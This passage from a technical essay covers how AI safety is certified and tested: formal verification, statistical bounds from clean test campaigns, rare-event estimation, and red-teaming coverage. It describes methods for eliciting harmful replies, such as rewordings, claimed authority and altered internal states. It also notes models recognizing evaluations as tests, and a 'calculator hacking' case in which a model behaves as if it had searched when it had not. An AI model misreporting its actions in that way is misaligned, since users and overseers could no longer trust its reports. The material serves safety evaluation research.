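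The definition of safety may be a bigger problem for the language model. The check used ten adversarial prompts, and the margin of 1.0 seems to be the share of prompts the model handled safely. This share jumps when a reply changes from safe to unsafe, so no finite L can bound its rate of change. A valid ball would need a continuous quantity, such as the difference between the scores of a refusal and its closest alternative.

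Scrivens also ran the experiment with 50 prompts. The model failed 20 of 49 safety checks and was unsafe at the end of training, with a score of 0.98. The final model would have been safe if training had started from safe weights and kept only accepted updates, and if every ball had been valid. Scrivens presents the experiment as a test of the mechanism, not of production safety. To certify a language model, the method still needs a proven L and a suitable margin.

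### Certificates for feedback loops

When a model's output becomes its next input, a verifier can treat a fixed number of steps as one deep network, but the bounds usually get looser with every step. Scrivens's controllers run in such a loop, and the value of L given by a general formula grows exponentially with the running time. For one controller with 240 weights, the formula gave 3,227, while a calculation that followed the actual path gave 112.

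A certificate for an unlimited number of steps needs a different kind of proof. One option is to find an invariant region, meaning that a single step from any state in the region leads to another state in it. If every state in the region is safe, a loop that starts there stays safe forever, and the verifier only has to examine one step. Another option is a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that decreases at every step until the system settles. (It has the same namesake as the Lyapunov exponent but is a different thing.)

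Verifiers can already check such proofs for small systems. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 problems about invariant regions for control tasks with two to six state variables. The best tools solved them all, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. They also solved all 80 problems about a Lyapunov function for a simulated drone with six state variables.

Contraction makes these proofs much easier. If every step shrinks the distance between two states to at most 90% of its previous value, any ball around the loop's fixed point is an invariant region. Errors in the bounds also stay small. An error of 0.001 per step adds up to at most 0.01 over any number of steps, because the earlier errors keep shrinking. Troxell and colleagues use the same principle to build networks they know to be safe. They stack layers that each shrink differences, so changing the input barely changes the output,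 even in a very deep network.

In a chaotic loop, small differences grow, so even a tiny region soon stretches so far that the bounds give almost no information about the state. A certificate may still be possible if the property being checked doesn't depend on the exact state. For example, the rule that doubles a number and drops the whole-number part is chaotic, but its output always stays in the range from 0 to 1 because only the fractional part is kept.

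Fractal basin boundaries make it hard to prove which outcome the loop reaches. Such a proof needs to establish an invariant region around the desired outcome and show that every starting point in the certified set enters it. Near the boundary, transient chaos can stretch the set across several basins before it reaches that region, so the verifier has to divide the set into very small pieces. Jones's proofs for the soft-token loop certify neighborhoods with radii of only around 10^(−205), even for a stable cycle.

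A loop that produces ordinary text is harder to certify. Its state is a growing context, and there is no obvious measure of distance between two contexts, so contraction has no clear meaning. A separate program can still enforce an invariant, for example by blocking every token outside an approved list. The proof then shows that every token comes from the list, but someone still has to show that no harmful text can be made from those tokens.

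### Properties without a formal definition

A common objection to verification is that a proof needs an exact statement to prove, and "the model is harmless" isn't exact. Whether a reply does harm depends on who reads it, what they already know, and what they do next. A verifier can prove that an image classifier's answer stays the same within a radius of 0.1 of a given input, but nobody has specified exactly which network outputs are harmful.

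Statistical certificates for language models define harm by the verdict of a judge, which can be a person, a program or another model. The guarantee is then only as reliable as the judge, and judges can be very inaccurate. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, for example, the automatic judge made failures look almost twice as common as they were. Certifying the judge separately helps. If the judge flags at most 1% of replies, and the harmful replies it misses make up at most 2% of all replies, then at most 3% are harmful. But the second limit depends on labels from people, who can disagree or be wrong.

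Another reply is to prove narrower properties that have a definition, for instance that a model never outputs a particular password. A robustness certificate proves something narrower still, that the model gives the same decision throughout a region, whether or not that decision is right. If someone has checked the decision at one point, and the same decision is right for the whole region, the certificate extends that check to inputs nobody could test one by one. A model that wrongly complies with a request can also be certified to comply with every nearby version of it.

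The objection therefore rules out a mathematical proof that a model is harmless in general, but not proofs of specific properties that help keep it safe. Similarly, developers of conventional software can prove that a program never reads memory it shouldn't without proving that the program is good for its users. For language models, the list of properties that are both precise and important is still short.

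## How much red-teaming covers

Most properties that matter in a language model have no certificate, so developers rely on tests. Some tests sample ordinary use, while others are red-teaming, a search for inputs that make a model behave badly. A test suite's coverage is the portion of possible inputs that the tests justify a conclusion about.

### What a clean test campaign proves

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share p of a population of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs from that population independently and at random. The probability that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen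 a complication.

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be almost 0.1%, or nearly a million failures in a billion uses. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million takes three million clean tests.

The calculation uses only p, so the bound holds whether the boundary is smooth, fractal or riddled. But the bound limits only how often failures occur, not what someone can find by searching. At a failure rate of 0.1%, even someone trying inputs at random would find a failure after 1,000 attempts on average.

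The bound also depends on how the tester works:

- If the 3,000 tests are 100 scenarios in 30 wordings each, and failures depend mostly on the scenario, the effective n is closer to 100 and the limit closer to 3%.
- If the judge misses half of all failures, the limit doubles.
- If a developer finds failures and retrains the model until the same 3,000 prompts pass, the bound no longer applies, because the prompts have influenced the model.

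### Sampling from real use

The population that tests are drawn from matters as much as the number of tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, keep the beginning of each, and let the new model write the next reply. These tests are also harder for a model to recognize as tests. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

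The predicted rates of misbehavior were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. More samples from the same simulation would not have corrected it.

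They also audited about 700,000 items from real use for new kinds of misbehavior. The 3/n rule would give a limit of about 0.0004%, but their threshold was 0.00286%, nearly seven times as high, because they assumed that the audit would reliably detect a new kind of misbehavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. An audit of this size would probably miss much rarer failures. Even in a sample of one million conversations, a failure that occurs once in ten million has only about a 10% chance of appearing.

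### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A test sample with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't provide an estimate of it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a count of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10^(−10) from one of 10^(−20). To estimate the rate, a tester has to assume some regularity that connects the failures to things the sample does contain.

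One such source of information is how close each prompt comes to failing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. A prompt that passes a single test can therefore still have a measurable probability of failing.

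Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability p and convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple law for the highest scores. The score that only one prompt in n exceeds should rise in a straight line with ln n. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

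In terms of p, the line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10^(−16), and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^(−8). The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^(−4) for one prompt in 10,000 and 10^(−2) for one in 100,000. Testers can therefore use 1,000 prompts that produced no failures to forecast that rarer prompts will fail one time in 100. They can measure such small probabilities because the probability of a fixed piece of text can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities.

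Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among up to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes much less computation to calculate than the probability of any harmful reply.

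The method assumes that the worst prompts in deployment continue the trend of the worst ones in the test set, that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that users don't adapt their prompts to the model. A narrow, isolated failure region would break the first assumption. In the invented example, suppose one prompt in 100,000 falls in a region where the model fails nine times in ten, while the prompts around it are no riskier than usual. A set of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing the region. The ten highest scores would then be the same as before, and the forecast of 1% would be too low by a factor of 90.

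### Shifting the sample toward failures

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the sample and then corrects for the increase. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal state so that it produces harmful replies more often. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to produce a reply, that reply counts as a hundredth of a failure. With 500 replies, they could estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would usually contain no failures.

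The estimate is correct on average only if the altered model can produce every harmful reply the original can. Angell and colleagues can guarantee this by mixing in some of the original model's behavior. But if the alteration doesn't make a kind of failure more common, that kind stays about as rare in the sample as before, so a few hundred replies will probably miss it.

An estimate that is accurate for one prompt may also be far off for similar prompts. The team had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

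*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to the inputs instead of the replies, using school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% would take ten million ordinary samples. But the failures were clustered. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when one fraction was 2/7. The method starts with random values and repeatedly shifts toward those that appear in failures. In the best case, this reduced the number of runs by a factor of 156.

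After a round without failures, the method has no basis for changing its distribution, so it samples again from the same one. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and problem in which failures were too rare to measure. If failures were scattered and shared no values, the method would have no particular values to concentrate on.

### Climbing toward a failure in steps

Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks. The method needs a measure of how close an input comes to causing a failure, such as the network's highest score for any wrong answer minus its score for the right one.

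1. Draw random inputs and compute the score of each.
2. Keep a fixed share with the highest scores, for example the top tenth, and use the lowest score among them as the new level.
3. Copy these inputs until the sample is back to its original size, and move each copy around at random, rejecting any move that takes it below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches the point of failure.

If each round keeps a tenth of the sample and the sample reaches failure after six rounds, the estimated probability of failure is 10^(−6). The procedure would run forever on a network that never fails, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and return zero.

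The method assumes that the score rises gradually toward a failure and that small moves can follow it upward. This can hold even at a fractal boundary. In the 50-layer version of the map T where the thin intervals are the failures, the output at any other input between 0 and 1 is exactly proportional to the distance from the nearest failure. In exact arithmetic, the method could follow the output to a failure, as long as its moves shrink with the distance. Because the uncertainty exponent is 0.37, each round that keeps the closest tenth of its inputs reduces the distance by a factor of about 500, compared with a factor of ten at a smooth boundary.

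An isolated spike, such as the one that three ReLU units can add between two tested inputs, has a simple boundary but is harder to find because no slope leads the copies to it. The method then returns zero or the rate of some other failure that a slope does lead to.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) move through a model's internal states, which are continuous, because text can't be changed in ever smaller steps. They estimated probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5) in models with one to four layers, using about four billion runs to get each reference value. Earlier methods that searched the text itself often found no trigger and returned zero. The new method avoids most of these zeros, but it relies on a fitted distribution of internal states, and some estimates were far too low where that distribution was wrong in the tails.

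In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of extreme behavior using only a model's replies. They generate prompts from a short list of random numbers, which they can change gradually, and score each reply by its length or repetitiveness. With as few as 200 prompts, they could estimate the probability of extremely long replies from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These probabilities apply to the artificial distribution of prompts, and the team warns against reading them as rates in real use.

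*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a reply. It allocates more samples to unfinished replies whose internal states suggest that a failure is coming. This works only for failures that the internal states signal in advance.

### Mapping regions of failure

Red-teaming usually produces a collection of successful attacks without showing how they are related. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tried to map whole regions of possible prompts instead. A language model rates each prompt from 0 to 1 on how indirectly it makes its request and on how much authority the speaker claims. The two ratings place the prompt in a cell on a 25 by 25 grid.

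The search starts with 100 prompts. It repeatedly picks one, changes it and sends it to the target model. Two other models rate the reply in ten categories of harm, and the highest rating becomes the prompt's score. Each cell keeps only the highest-scoring prompt found so far. A cell counts as a failure if its score is above 0.5. The table gives the results after 15,000 queries to each model.

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
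|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with at least one prompt | 394 (63.0%) | 227 (36.3%) | 452 (72.3%) |
| Of these, cells above 0.5 | 370 (93.9%) | 146 (64.3%) | 0 |
| Average score of these cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The 93.9% for Llama-3-8B is a share of cells, not a failure rate, because a cell exceeds the threshold if a single prompt in it does, even if the model refused all the others. The conclusion is also limited by cells with no prompts, which make up 37% of the grid for Llama-3-8B and 64% for GPT-OSS-20B.

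GPT-5-Mini never scored above 0.50, which Munshi and colleagues describe as a hard ceiling. The scoring formula may partly explain this ceiling. According to their list of settings, the score gives equal weight to the judges' votes and their probability ratings. If the score was computed this way, a reply that both judges vote safe can't score above 0.5. The result would still mean that the search found no reply that both judges agreed was unsafe.

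For GPT-OSS-20B, cells above and below the threshold were mixed together, and Munshi and colleagues conclude that small changes to a prompt can flip the outcome. This is possible, but neighboring cells contain different prompts, which may ask for different things. The search may also have been more thorough in some cells than in others, and the target model's replies were randomly sampled. In a shorter experiment with five other models, the number of failing cells for some models varied greatly between runs. For Mistral Large 3, it averaged 146 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 77.

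The broken pattern can't show that the boundary is fractal. The grid is only 25 cells wide, so it spans about 1.4 powers of ten in scale, and randomly scattered cells can look fractal over such a short range. Each cell has only one value, so the map can't show any finer detail. A finer grid would not help much if the rating model's errors are larger than 0.04, the width of a cell. Because the grid reduces every prompt to two numbers, a simple boundary among prompts could look jagged on the map, and a complicated one could disappear within the cells.

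### When the published prompt is the exception

An informal experiment found failures concentrated around one well-known test, a scenario published in 2024 that pressures a model to trade on inside information. The experimenters wrote 200 versions of it with the same meaning, in four groups of different lengths, and ran each version and the original 100 times on several models.

Claude Sonnet 4 never failed on any version. Llama 3.3 failed more than 85% of the time on the published prompt but only about 1% of the time on shorter versions. Qwen 3's failure rate was 0% on much shorter versions and about 30% on slightly shorter ones. Both Llama and Qwen failed more often on versions close in length to the original, so the weakness was not limited to a single prompt.

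The experimenters suspect that the published prompt had entered the training data, but they don't know why this would make the models fail more. A much shorter version may also put less pressure on a model, even if it means the same thing. Whatever the cause, a tester who used only the published prompt would have greatly overestimated how often Llama 3.3 fails in such situations. A tester who used only short versions would have missed the problem. Testing a range of variants, including some unpublished ones, protects against both mistakes.

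### What a test report should contain

Readers can't judge coverage from a count of passes and failures alone. A red-teaming report should also state which inputs the tester sampled, what happened at neighboring inputs and in repeated runs, and exactly which system produced the results. The table gives an example, with invented numbers, for a model that should refuse to help with fraud.

| Item | Invented entry |
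|---|---|
| Inputs sampled | 3,000 prompts drawn at random from one month of users' requests about payments |
| Failures | 0 |
| Rewordings | 300 refused requests with 20 rewordings each; 90 of 6,000 rewordings failed, from 24 requests |
| Repeated runs | 20,000 inputs run a second time; 6 decisions changed (0.03%) |
| Pairs of embeddings 0.1 apart | 800 of 20,000 had different decisions (4.0%) |
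| Pairs 0.01 apart | 252 of 20,000 (1.26%) |
| Pairs 0.001 apart | 80 of 20,000 (0.40%) |
| Estimated uncertainty exponent | 0.50 ± 0.05, on lines between refused and answered prompts |
| System tested | Fingerprint of the weights file, system prompt, decoding settings, number format, GPU type, software version and batch size |

The tests in the first two rows show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, but only for requests like the ones sampled. All the failures among the rewordings came from 24 of the 300 requests. If failures had occurred independently at the same 1.5% rate, about 78 requests would have had at least one. The next tests should therefore concentrate on requests like those 24.

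Based on the repeated runs, noise would account for about 6 of the 80 changed decisions at a distance of 0.001, too few to explain the result. The exponent of 0.5 comes from all three distances, since moving 100 times closer reduced the share of changed decisions by a factor of only 10. The distances span only that factor of 100, so the measurement can't determine whether the boundary stays rough below 0.001.

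The last row lists the changes after which the results expire, such as retraining or a different batch size. Prompts included in the report may end up in training data, so the developer can instead publish the sampling method and give the prompts to an independent evaluator.

These tests take 149,000 replies, 120,000 of them for the exponent. Measuring the exponent is probably a poor use of replies for a chatbot that accepts only typed text, because users can't reach points 0.001 apart in the embedding space. The same 120,000 replies could instead test 20 rewordings of each of 6,000 more requests, and rewording is a change that users actually make. The exponent is more useful for a system that reads images or sensor data, where inputs vary by tiny amounts, or for a feedback loop in which small differences can grow. Describing the sample and the system takes almost no effort, and without that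 information a reader can't tell what even a perfect score covers.
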